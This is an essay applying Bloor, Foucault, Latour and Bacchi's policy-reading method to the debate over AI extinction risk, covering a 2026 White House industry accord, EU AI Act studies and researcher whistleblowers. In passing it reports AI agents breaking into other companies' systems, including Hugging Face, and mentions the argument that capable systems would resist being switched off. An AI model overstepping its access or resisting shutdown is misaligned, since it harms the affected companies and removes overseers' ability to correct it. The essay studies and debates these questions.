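Bloor would object to explaining belief in N-rays by national pride and wishful thinking, but belief in X-rays by the fact that X-rays exist. The French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays as a new kind of radiation in 1903, and dozens of scientists reported seeing their effects. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904, he secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus in the dark, and the observers still reported the effects. Bloor would have the historian ask the same questions about believers in both kinds of ray, including what they had learned to look for, whom they trusted and what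 equipment they had. He did not deny that X-rays exist, and he allowed that the physical world is among the causes of belief.

Bloor's principle resembles bracketing because it explains beliefs without first judging whether they are true. It differs from Foucault's archaeology because Bloor wanted to find causes, while Foucault said he was only describing rules. Bloor also did not need to bracket meaning. Applied to AI, his principle would require explaining Geoffrey Hinton's alarm and Yann LeCun's confidence by the same kinds of causes, such as their training, friends, employers and experience with the machines. This is a stricter form of the demand that anyone who offers a debunking argument apply it to both sides.

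The usual objection is that true and false beliefs often have different causes. If one person believes it is raining because she can see the rain, and another because his horoscope said so, that difference is the most useful thing to know about them. A follower of Bloor can record the difference, since seeing and reading horoscopes are both causes of belief, but he cannot say that she believes it because it is true. This is a weakness, because "they noticed that it was true" is sometimes the best short explanation of why people changed their minds. Better machines may be part of the reason people began to take AI warnings seriously, and a historian who never considers whether the warnings describe those machines correctly could miss this.

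### Not asking, having no answer, and being false

Someone who brackets the claim that AI could cause human extinction sets aside whether it is true, and so needs no evidence about AI. Someone else may hold that the question has no answer, because truth varies between societies or because "superintelligence" is too vague for any claim about it to be true or false. They need a philosophical argument about truth or an argument about the word's meaning. Someone who thinks the claim is false or very improbable needs evidence and arguments about AI.

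Being undecided about whether claims of AI risk are true is different from setting the question aside. Someone who finds the evidence inconclusive has asked the question, and new evidence could change her mind. New evidence about AI would make no difference to a historian who had set the question aside.

People slide from one of these positions to another, and Foucault may have done so too. According to Dreyfus and Rabinow, his archaeology starts out neutral about whether the claims of earlier periods were true, but some passages imply that all truth, including that of past ages, is only a construction of its time. If so, he moved from not asking whether the claims were true to holding that the question has no answer, without arguing for the change.

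In the debate about AI, the more common slip is from not asking whether a claim is true to treating it as false, often through a single word. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the 2023 pause letter by complaining of "fearmongering and AI hype". Hype is exaggeration, so calling a warning hype implies that the danger is smaller than the warning suggests. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the size of the risk.

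"Speculative" is harder to judge because it has two meanings. It can mean that a claim goes beyond present evidence, which is true of any forecast of extinction, as many forecasters admit. It can also mean that the claim is improbable. A critic can get people to agree that a claim is speculative in the first sense and then argue as though they had agreed that it is improbable.

### O'Sullivan on the politics of superintelligence

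James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, published a forceful essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in the magazine Noema in December 2025. It traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation, through Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's book, to the effective altruists who funded research and the executives who used the idea to raise money. O'Sullivan uses much of Foucault's vocabulary, including "genealogy" and "apparatus". Towards the end he brackets the question of whether AGI will arrive, saying that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on it, though some of his other claims do depend on the size of the risk.

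| O'Sullivan's claim | Does it need a verdict on the risk? |
|---|---|
| Talk of superintelligence is "a sophisticated apparatus of power" | No. A true warning can also give power to the people who issue it. |
| The inevitability of superintelligence "is manufactured through specific choices" | No. People who fear superintelligence and want to prohibit it also deny that it is inevitable. |
| Company heads' warnings are "politics masked as predictions" | Not if he means that the predictions have political uses. Yes, if he means that they are worthless as predictions. |
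| Bostrom "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse" | Yes. Laundering makes something look cleaner than it is. |
| The companies' safety work is "elaborate safety theatre" | Not directly. It needs evidence about whether the work makes their systems safer. |
| Neglecting present institutions is "the larger risk" | Yes. He is comparing the sizes of two risks. |

The last claim is the most important, because it is about what governments should put first. O'Sullivan has good evidence for one side of the comparison, such as warehouses where an algorithm directs workers' every movement. For the other, he mostly relies on words such as "hypothetical", "imaginary" and "non-existent". Superintelligence does not exist, but every risk concerns something that has not happened yet, and if extinction were fairly likely, the comparison would have a different result.

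He does offer one argument about whether the predictions are true. He writes that since the middle of the twentieth century researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI in a couple of decades, and the date has kept moving back. This is a fair reason to distrust confident dates. But it is little help in judging how a superintelligent machine would behave, and a forecast that has been wrong several times can still come true.

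O'Sullivan also argues that because we do not understand what kind of systems we are building, it is reckless to put public money and attention into a single speculative future. The same ignorance is a reason for caution about building them, as the signatories of the pause letter said. O'Sullivan's own proposals reflect this caution, suggesting that developers might have to demonstrate safety before release and that treaties might limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction would support both.

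In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after the 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reach a similar view of priorities, but they defend the factual claim it depends on, that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. In their view, AI cannot compete with people for resources while it depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligence would presumably see this and preserve humanity. Fully automating mines, factories and power plants would take a long time, and people could step in at each stage.

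A reader can dispute these premises. A system that currently depends on people has a reason to keep them only until it can do without them, and Richards and colleagues concede that a fully automated economy would change the picture. One of the group is a vice president at Google. But they give reasons that others could answer, and simply calling something "speculative" does not.

### When a decision cannot wait

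Bracketing the question of truth lets people who disagree about AI risk work together on the history of the warnings and check each other's sources. A historian who does this is also less likely to divide experts into heroes and fools according to what she already believes, and she can examine assumptions that both camps share. In the interview *Is It Really Important to Think*, Foucault (1982) said that critique means finding out what unexamined ways of thinking our accepted practices rest on, not saying that things are not good as they are. Someone who sees AI safety as a technical problem, for example, may never have asked why engineers should be the ones to solve it.

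The case against bracketing the question of truth is strongest when somebody has to act. In the summer of 1976 the volcano La Soufrière, on the French island of Guadeloupe, began to emit steam and ash. Two scientists quarrelled in public, with Claude Allègre warning of serious danger and Haroun Tazieff insisting there was none. The authorities evacuated some 70,000 people for months, but no major eruption followed. Nine years later Colombian officials failed to evacuate the town of Armero, and mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed more than 20,000 people. A student of Foucault could write a good study of either case, covering who had the standing to speak, how the scientists' rivalries affected their statements, and how a distant government treated the people living under the volcano. But officials deciding whether to evacuate needed to know how likely an eruption was.

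Research that sets aside whether a risk is real can reveal the costs of a safeguard, but not the probability of the disaster it is meant to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and would certainly prevent a disaster costing 100. It is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 2%, because 2% of 100 is 2. A historian who has set aside the question of risk might find that the safeguard would hand the market to two large companies, which raises its real cost to 5 and the threshold to 5%. A minister ought to know that. But the historian cannot say whether the chance is 1% or 10%, and a minister who waits for an answer goes without the safeguard in the meantime.

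In "Questions of Method", Foucault discussed a similar complaint, that his work on prisons had a paralysing effect on the people who worked in them. He answered that he wanted them to stop knowing what to do, so that things they had done without thinking would become difficult. This is a reasonable aim for a prison service that has run in much the same way for 150 years, but it is less reasonable for AI risk, where the danger, if it is real, may arrive within a decade.

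Ministers can make some decisions while setting aside the question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A rule requiring AI companies to report when their systems break into other people's computers would protect the victims even if the chance of extinction were nil. Ministers cannot set the question aside when deciding whether to halt the training of the most capable models, because the cost would be enormous and the main benefit depends on the risk.

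### Latour's worry about critique

Critics who don't judge whether a claim is true may still help people who have already made up their minds about it. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who helped to found science studies, raised this possibility in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), an essay that troubled many of his colleagues. He quoted a memo by the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who admitted that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side but advised Republicans to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue. Latour had spent years showing how uncertain scientific facts are while scientists are still establishing them, and he wondered whether he had supplied the argument that Luntz was using. He wrote that students were learning that nobody has unbiased access to truth, while extremists used the same argument to destroy evidence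 that could save lives.

He also described a trick that lets critics always be right. They treat things they distrust, such as religion, as "fairies" onto which believers project their wishes. They treat things they trust, such as economics or sociology, as solid facts that explain why the believers behave as they do. They never treat the same thing both ways, so they never notice the inconsistency. O'Sullivan comes close to this when he treats superintelligence as a projection and the pursuit of profit as the hard fact behind it. Some people who fear extinction do the reverse, attributing the sceptics' views to their salaries while attributing their own fear to the evidence.

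The simplest of several replies to the essay is that Luntz did not need French sociology. American tobacco companies were spreading doubt about the science of smoking in the 1950s, before science studies existed, and Latour himself allowed that bad people will use any weapon at hand. Luntz's method also differed from bracketing. He posed as undecided about a question he knew scientists had nearly settled, while someone who brackets a question says openly that she is not trying to answer it.

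Other readers have disputed what Latour was recommending. Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, treats the essay as the kind of self-criticism that sociologists of science expect from one another. This fits Latour's statement that he was not changing course or giving up constructivism. He wanted critics to get closer to facts and to study them as "matters of concern", by which he meant things together with the people, instruments and disputes that hold them in place. In *Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, a discourse researcher replies that critique does not need replacing and still depends on precise empirical work. That is good advice, but precise research into who funded a warning does not establish whether the warning is true.

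Latour's example applies only partly to AI. Climate scientists had measurements and broad agreement by 2003, while nobody has either for extinction from AI. A critic who doubts the AI warnings is therefore not in Luntz's position, but she would come closer to it if she kept describing the warnings as only politics while the evidence for them grew.

### A test for readers

A reader can test a critical conclusion by supposing that the warning is true and asking whether the conclusion still holds. If AI could end humanity, it would still be true that the fear has a traceable history, that rich donors helped to spread it, that company heads gained influence by voicing it, and that algorithms are treating warehouse workers badly. The proposal to give citizens more say over AI would also stand, and would probably become more urgent.

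Other conclusions would be wrong if the danger were real and enormous. The warnings would not be a distraction, Bostrom would not have lent respectability to an idea that did not deserve it, and the neglect of present institutions would not obviously be the greater risk. Anyone who wants to keep these conclusions has to argue, as Richards and colleagues do, that the danger is small.

Conversely, if the warning is false, the signatories may still have been sincere and may understand neural networks better than their critics, but the case for halting the most advanced research loses most of its force.

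A conclusion that holds whether a warning is true or false can still call for different action in each case. If AI companies are gaining power from a true warning, the remedy is to give someone else the job of acting on it. If the warning is false, governments can stop treating it as a reason to listen to the companies.

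## Problematization and Bacchi's method for reading policy

In his last years Foucault used the word problematization for the process by which people come to treat something as a problem that needs an answer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a prosecutor could have treated the break-in as a crime, an engineer as a fault in the test environment, and a campaigner as a reason to stop building such agents, and each would have wanted a different response. Carol Bacchi, who taught politics at the University of Adelaide, has since built a method for reading policy on Foucault's idea.

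### How things become problems

Foucault used the word "problematization" throughout six lectures on frank speech, which he gave in English at Berkeley in the autumn of 1983, but explained it only at the end. In *On Parrehesia* (Foucault, 1983), to study a problematization is to ask how and why certain behaviour or processes became a problem. A historian of madness, for example, would ask why people at a given moment classed some behaviour as mad while ignoring very similar behaviour.

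Some readers had called this "historical idealism", as if Foucault thought madness or crime existed only in people's minds. He replied that his work was "not a way of denying the reality of such phenomena", and that something real was the target of regulation each time. He described a problematization as an "answer" to a real situation. Nobody could have deduced the answer from the situation alone, though a historian can see afterwards which part of the world it responded to. Particular people give the answer, even if so many others repeat it that it becomes anonymous.

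One of Foucault's remarks is hard to reconcile with the rest. He would not say that what doctors call schizophrenia corresponds to something real, yet he insisted that this had nothing to do with idealism. He may have meant that the patients' troubles are real but that the diagnosis groups very different troubles together. We can't tell from the wording, because an editor compiled the text from tape recordings and revised many sentences, and Foucault never corrected it.

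In a 1984 interview quoted in *On Problematization*, an essay on his late work, Foucault called problematization the common element of everything he had written since his history of madness. *Critical reproblemization*, which dates the notion to 1983, cautions that such redescriptions of his earlier work can mislead. The caution is justified here, because in 1969 Foucault had deliberately set aside the question of who was really mad. His later assurance that there had always been a real target is an addition that the earlier books do not support.

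### Working back from a proposal

Bacchi introduced her method, "What's the problem represented to be?" (WPR), in a 1999 book on women and public policy. In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, Bacchi (2012) starts from the premise that what people propose to do about something shows what they think needs to change. A government that offers women training courses to help them win promotion implies that a lack of training holds them back. Quotas, or disciplining managers who passed women over, would imply a different problem. Bacchi calls the problem implied by a proposal a "problem representation".

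The proposal can be implicit. A government that commits itself to "community cohesion" implies that the community lacks it. Bacchi wants to understand a policy better than its makers do, by bringing out what they never thought to question. The analyst does not try to find out what they intended or how they hoped to present the policy to voters.

She asks seven things:

1. What problem does this particular policy or proposal imply?
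2. What assumptions does that representation of the problem depend on?
3. How did it come about?
4. What does it leave out, and how else could people think about the problem?
5. What effects does it have?
6. Where do people produce, spread and defend it, and how have others challenged it, or how could they?
7. What do analysts find when they put the same questions to their own proposals?

Bacchi uses "effects" to mean limits on what people can talk about, changes in how they see themselves, and material consequences for their lives. From early on, she asked analysts to examine their own proposals, but many overlooked the request, so in 2016 she made it a numbered question. She says analysts need not answer all the other questions explicitly but should always address this one.

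### The European Union's AI documents

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones such as software for hiring, and leaves most of the rest alone. Pham and Davies (2024), in *What problems is the AI act solving?*, took these tiers as their proposal and worked backwards from them. They repeatedly read documents that the European Commission and its expert group on AI published between April 2018 and April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, and returned to Bacchi's questions as they coded the text.

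They found two problematizations. In one, Europe needs AI in order to be productive. In the other, some AI is risky and threatens citizens' rights. A 2020 Commission white paper contains both, since it promises to make European industry more competitive and also calls on the EU to defend its values against high-risk applications. The risk tiers made the two compatible, because the Commission could restrict a small part of AI and promote the rest.

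Pham and Davies also argue that the documents present Europe as an exceptional actor and a single political community, with officials repeatedly describing a more trustworthy and ethical AI "made in Europe". They ask whether the rights that the Act protects include those of "people on the move", such as refugees, and whether anyone considered AI's effects on the rest of the world. They add that the documents portray the citizen much like a market participant.

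They acknowledge that they studied only European policy documents, leaving out companies, the press, national governments and campaigners. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" after the Commission had made its proposal, so the study does not cover the part of the final Act closest to the argument about losing control of AI. It also cannot show that Europe's flattering picture of itself is unusual, since American or Chinese officials may write about their own countries in the same way. Bacchi thinks her method suits comparisons, and a comparison would test this. Researchers would have to ask Europeans to find out whether any of them came to see themselves as the documents describe them.

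### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its text. The companies promise four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cybersecurity and biological or chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

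Only the controls in the first layer deal with the models directly, and the rest of the document is about whether those controls work. The implied problem is therefore that a company may fail to notice or correct what its models do. The signatories also wrote that the checks would give customers and the public confidence, which implies that a lack of confidence is part of the problem.

Accepting this means assuming that each company is the right body to take charge of its own technology and can find and repair a fault in time. People who fear losing control of AI dispute the second assumption, because a system that resisted correction would act before the board committee could meet. The signatories also measured safety by whether the technology operates "as intended". By that measure, a model that put ten thousand clerks out of work would count as safe if its makers intended that result.

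The accord's parts have different histories. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use internal controls and independent testing. For listed American companies, much of this practice goes back to a 2002 law that Congress passed after Enron collapsed and investors learned that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The term "alignment" came from researchers who wrote about superintelligence on web forums. The clause on hacking is much newer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A historian would still need the accord's drafts to show who borrowed each part and from where.

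The accord leaves out many subjects, including jobs, bias and privacy, but any one-page document leaves out almost everything. An omission is therefore informative mainly when the subject had been raised with the drafters, as the pace of development had been. The White House meeting followed suggestions from technology executives that companies slow down or risk losing control, yet the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

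The government's role is another. The accord names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes self-regulation but complains that companies still do not know when the government may intervene. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

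Other proposals imply other problems. The 2023 pause letter implied that companies were moving too fast. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands on 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which implies that the problem is too little cooperation. All of these diagnoses could be partly right.

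The accord's effects are harder to establish, because an analyst cannot find them in the text alone. One likely effect is on vocabulary. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. If officials comply, a report on faulty benefits software may have to call it super intelligence, which would make an ordinary harm harder to recognise. The accord also presents the public mainly as customers who need reassurance, though they may not accept that role.

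A voluntary promise may become legally enforceable, since the Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public commitments. One could measure the accord's effect on safety by comparing the signatories a year later with companies whose heads attended the meeting but didn't sign, such as Microsoft and AMD.

Trump defended the accord as "almost like a constitution", and Mark Zuckerberg called it a starting point. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Some of them have since signed a different account of what AI needs. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that by early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had signed ten principles for "a human-centred approach" to AI, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference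 organisation. A company's signature is therefore a poor guide to what its leaders think the problem is.

Finally, the analyst has to examine her own proposals. If she points out that a government agency is missing, she probably wants one, which implies that the problem is unsupervised companies. She also assumes that officials would understand the reports and act on them in the public's interest. The British institute's decision to drop bias from its remit in 2025 is a reason to doubt that officials' priorities would stay the same for long.

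### Turning the questions on a critic

This last step is most useful to people who are already sure what the real problem is. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that the Act may fall far short of its promise to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, because it leaves key regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or ways for people to seek redress. The obvious remedy is independent oversight and a right to complain. Those who propose this remedy for present harms could put Bacchi's questions to their own proposal.

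Redress implies that the problem is companies judging their own compliance while the people they harm have nowhere to take a complaint. It works best if the harm falls on an identifiable person who can find out about it, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. The idea comes from a legal tradition in which courts usually deal with damage after it has happened.

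That tradition offers little to a worker who loses her job without anyone infringing her rights, and nothing after a disaster that leaves nobody to complain. The proposal would encourage people to see themselves as rights holders and would give lawyers more influence, much as treating AI safety as a technical problem gives engineers more influence. Legal scholars and rights organisations are its most likely defenders, while companies will probably object to the cost.

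The proposal may still be good. An independent regulator would help rejected applicants and might also help against larger dangers. But a critic who accuses safety researchers of ignoring present harms should notice that her own remedy would do little about the harm they fear.

### Complaints from people who use the method

*A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach* (Rönnblom and Edwards, 2025) is a friendly critique. Malin Rönnblom has used WPR for years and has written with Bacchi, and she and Edwards, both feminists, have just edited a book of studies that use it. They put WPR's citations at around 19,000, half of them since 2020, and think it is popular partly because it looks easy.

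Rönnblom and Edwards complain that researchers treat Bacchi's questions as a recipe. These researchers say they are looking for problem representations, then search a policy for the problems it mentions. For example, governments usually propose gender equality measures that try to "fix" women, but a researcher may also count a sentence about men's privilege as a problem representation, though nobody proposes to do anything about it. Rönnblom and Edwards suspect that some researchers want to be fair to the policy makers' intentions, and that others learn the questions without the theory behind them.

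They rely on their experience of teaching and reviewing, and decline to give examples because naming and shaming would be "deeply un-feminist". Bacchi has criticised a specific study, on the European Climate Pact. Bacchi gives it some praise but objects that its author began by looking for recurring phrases instead of proposals, and wrote about how people see climate change as a problem.

If we work back from what the accord proposes, the problem lies in the companies' own models. The signatories promise to monitor those models but promise nothing about who may buy laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA. A careless reader might take biological and chemical threats to be the problem because the signatories mention them.

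Rönnblom and Edwards also say that WPR takes no normative or political position, since it contains no suggestions for political change. They find this hard to reconcile with feminism, which aims for change. Rönnblom has added a question about strategies for change for people who work on gender equality, and other researchers have added questions about geography or brought in a postcolonial perspective.

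In practice the refusal is hard to maintain. Bacchi wants researchers to examine their assumptions partly because these may have "deleterious consequences", and nobody can call a consequence harmful without some standard of harm. Treating the pace of development as the accord's most important omission likewise assumes that pace matters. An analyst does better to state her standard so that readers can disagree with it.

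Rönnblom and Edwards suggest that research using this method may do more to secure the place of knowledge in a democracy than answering attacks on knowledge with incontrovertible facts, a response they think tends to reproduce the interests of those who govern. This is doubtful for the accord. The public most needs to know whether the companies' controls work, which a competent auditor could find out but someone working through Bacchi's questions could not.

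### Are there only problem representations?

Bacchi tells researchers that there are no "problems" as such, only problem representations. She could mean that a troubling condition becomes a particular kind of problem only when somebody proposes to change something, or that nothing exists apart from how people represent it. Her method needs only the first claim, which is nearly true by definition.

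Bacchi's statements about reality and representation are in tension. In *Problem representations part II* (2018), she repeats a line from her 1999 book that "there is no assumption that there is a reality that stands outside representation", and denies that problem representations are competing interpretations of a real problem. But in 2012 she wrote that she was not ignoring the "troubling conditions" in people's lives, and that her claim countered the assumption that one truth is as good as another.

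In her discussion of Pham and Davies, she also quotes the sociologist Mitchell Dean's remark that "There is no such thing as risk in reality". Dean explained that risk is a way of making events calculable so that people can govern them. This describes an insurance table or the AI Act's tiers well, but the mudflow that destroyed Armero would have killed the same people even if nobody had ever calculated a risk.

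The stronger claim also undermines the method. Pham and Davies's objection that European officials overlooked people on the move depends on such people existing and AI affecting them. Bacchi could answer that an analyst can identify an omission by comparing one representation with another. But the analyst would then have no way of saying that one is more accurate. If Bacchi prefers the one with better effects on people's lives, those effects must be real for her preference to make sense.

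The break-in at Hugging Face raises the same difficulty. The agents were in the company's systems whatever its staff called the event, though Bacchi might rightly say that the staff had already represented it as an intrusion before anyone drafted the accord. Someone who thinks there is nothing beyond representations cannot ask whether the accord's four layers would have kept the agents out, which is the first thing a minister would want to know.

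Foucault's account leaves room for the minister's question, because he thought the thing people problematize is related to how they problematize it. That doesn't make their answer a good one. Accusations of witchcraft often followed real illnesses and cattle deaths, even though there were no witches. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were also responding to a real situation, namely powerful new language models and arguments about what later ones might do. Foucault's denial commits him to the reality of the models and the arguments. Extinction had not happened, and he could accept everything about the situation and still think the signatories had misjudged it.

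## Parrhesia and dissent among AI researchers

Foucault's 1983 Berkeley lectures were mostly about *parrhesia*, a Greek word for frank speech. Athenians prided themselves on it, but in the late fifth century BC they began to worry about who should speak this way and how to recognise someone who really did. People who read warnings from AI researchers have a similar worry, especially when a researcher resigns to give one.

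### Five features of frank speech

In *Discourse and Truth*, Foucault (1983) describes the parrhesiast, or frank speaker, as someone who says everything he has in mind, which is roughly what the Greek word *parrhesia* means. Unlike an orator, who can persuade people of something he doesn't believe, the parrhesiast makes it obvious that the opinion is his own.

The parrhesiast also believes what he says, and according to Foucault what he says is true. Foucault found no ancient Greek text in which a parrhesiast doubts that he has the truth. The Greeks assumed that a person with the right moral qualities had access to it. Foucault thought that parrhesia in this sense could probably no longer occur, since Descartes had taught people to ask how they could be certain. Anyone who applies the word to a living researcher therefore has to settle for her sincere belief in what she says, without a guarantee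 that it is true.

The speaker must also be in danger. A grammar teacher can tell children the truth without being a parrhesiast. Plato was a parrhesiast when he criticised Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, because Dionysius could have had him killed. The danger can be smaller, such as losing a friend or, for an orator, losing popularity. A king generally cannot use parrhesia, because he risks nothing.

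In parrhesia, the danger to the speaker has to come from the listener's anger at the criticism. A defendant who incriminates himself at a trial may be sincere and in danger, but he isn't necessarily using parrhesia. The speaker is always the weaker party, so a pupil can use parrhesia towards a teacher but not the other way round. But in Athens the speaker also usually had to be a male citizen, an exclusion of the kind Foucault had listed in his 1970 lecture.

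Finally, the parrhesiast speaks because he feels it is his duty, though he could have kept silent. A confession under torture is not parrhesia, but a voluntary one may be.

Foucault returned to parrhesia in his last Collège lectures, in 1984, and put more weight on courage. Harcourt explains in *Introducing The Courage of Truth* that Foucault now said the speaker must at least risk ending his relationship with the listener, and that the listener also needs courage to accept a hurtful truth.

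### Prophets, sages and teachers

In the same lectures Foucault compared the parrhesiast with three other truth-tellers. The prophet passes on a god's words, often in riddles, about what is fated to happen. The sage knows how things are but says little and has no duty to speak. The teacher passes on a skill, as a doctor or a shoemaker does, and takes no risk in doing so. Foucault, a teacher himself, told his audience that "you do not need courage to teach".

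These roles can combine, and Foucault thought parrhesia now survives only when combined with one of the other three. Revolutionaries mix it with prophecy when they criticise the present in the name of a coming future. Scientists mix it with teaching when their work leads them to criticise prejudices or dominant institutions.

Most technical reports on AI are examples of the teacher's speech. In a system card, engineers explain what they measured, and their employer has approved every page. The argument that almost any capable system would resist being switched off is more like the sage's speech, since it describes how things are in general. Forecasts of extinction come closest to prophecy, but the comparison is unfair to careful forecasters, who speak in their own names and give reasons and probabilities. They can also turn out to be wrong if they name a year, whereas a prophet's riddle can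 fit any outcome.

Public resignations come closest to parrhesia, but a researcher who resigns usually also makes a forecast, and the risk she takes supports some of her claims better than others.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Right to Warn

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting, and announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024. In May he disclosed that he had refused to sign the agreement OpenAI gave to people who left, which permanently barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. His equity was worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for insiders who speak up, tells the story in detail in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

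On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published a Vox investigation of the agreements. The next day Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. So Kokotajlo risked the money but did not lose it, although people often write that he gave it up.

His refusal is an odd fit for Foucault's definition. He explained that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would want to say. When he took the greatest risk, he was securing the freedom to speak later. The disclosure in May was closer to parrhesia, because he told the public something that OpenAI had worked to hide. A reporter could also check it. More than 500 former employees may have signed such agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

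On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, they wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent it, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other ways of raising concerns have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

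Seven people signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" by name, and six signed anonymously. Of the seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked for a company the letter addressed, while four of the anonymous signatories were current OpenAI employees. Anonymous signatories aren't speaking frankly in Foucault's sense, since nobody can hold them to their opinion. But the people with the most to lose mostly withheld their names, which suggests they thought speaking out was dangerous.

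The named signatories have done fairly well since. Nanda kept his job and leads a research team, and two of the former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic. A researcher who criticises one AI company can evidently find work at another, at least for now. An engineer in an industry with a single employer would take a greater risk by making the same criticism.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger, while those at Anthropic understand it but believe they must get there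 first because nobody else will be responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares vest after six months, so he left with none. This became the headline of Mills's (2026) interview, published in *Scoop* the next day. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising.

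The shares Coxon gave up are weaker evidence of the risk of speaking than the headline suggests, because he would have lost them even if he had left silently. Kokotajlo, by contrast, would have kept his money by promising silence. By speaking, Coxon risked the goodwill of two former employers and perhaps of future ones. That is a danger in Foucault's sense, but nobody knows yet how large it is.

He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was worried about what competition would lead to, and told Mills that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His candour is to his credit, but it means he was not reporting any wrongdoing at Anthropic. His most useful testimony is about executives and senior researchers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that they choose sensible-sounding phrases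 for the press but "express fear privately". He was in a position to hear this, so it is evidence that the fear is sincere, which bears on the suspicion that company warnings are marketing. His three years in the laboratories make him what Foucault called a specific intellectual, though they give him no special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger may have come closer to parrhesia than Coxon, because he still worked for the company whose lack of a plan he admitted. But Anthropic may tolerate such remarks, in which case he risked little.

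### When the powerful agree, or do the warning

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies, was published in July 2026 and later endorsed by companies. Their approval does not show that signing was safe, since the signatories' courage depends on what they expected when they signed. If they already knew that their employers agreed, they were hardly challenging power. Foucault described a good king as one who tolerates honest advisers' criticism and a tyrant as one who ignores or punishes them. The companies behaved well by that standard, but endorsing a letter is also an easy way to weaken its criticism. The better test is whether a company then gives up any time or money in response.

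Chief executives are a harder case. Unlike kings, those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had something to lose, since boards can dismiss them and governments can regulate them. But the statement criticised nobody, and it is hard to think of anyone more powerful whom it would have angered. Their warning could therefore be sincere and true without being parrhesia. The executives who suggested in September 2026 that companies slow down came closer, because President Trump had called the alarm a hoax, but the danger to them still seems slight, given that he invited them to the White House.

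A company can risk a lot by speaking out. According to AIWI, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in January 2026 to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and a senior official warned of "supply chain risk". An executive who publicly defended such restrictions would be criticising a stronger party that could punish him.

### A critic who lost her post

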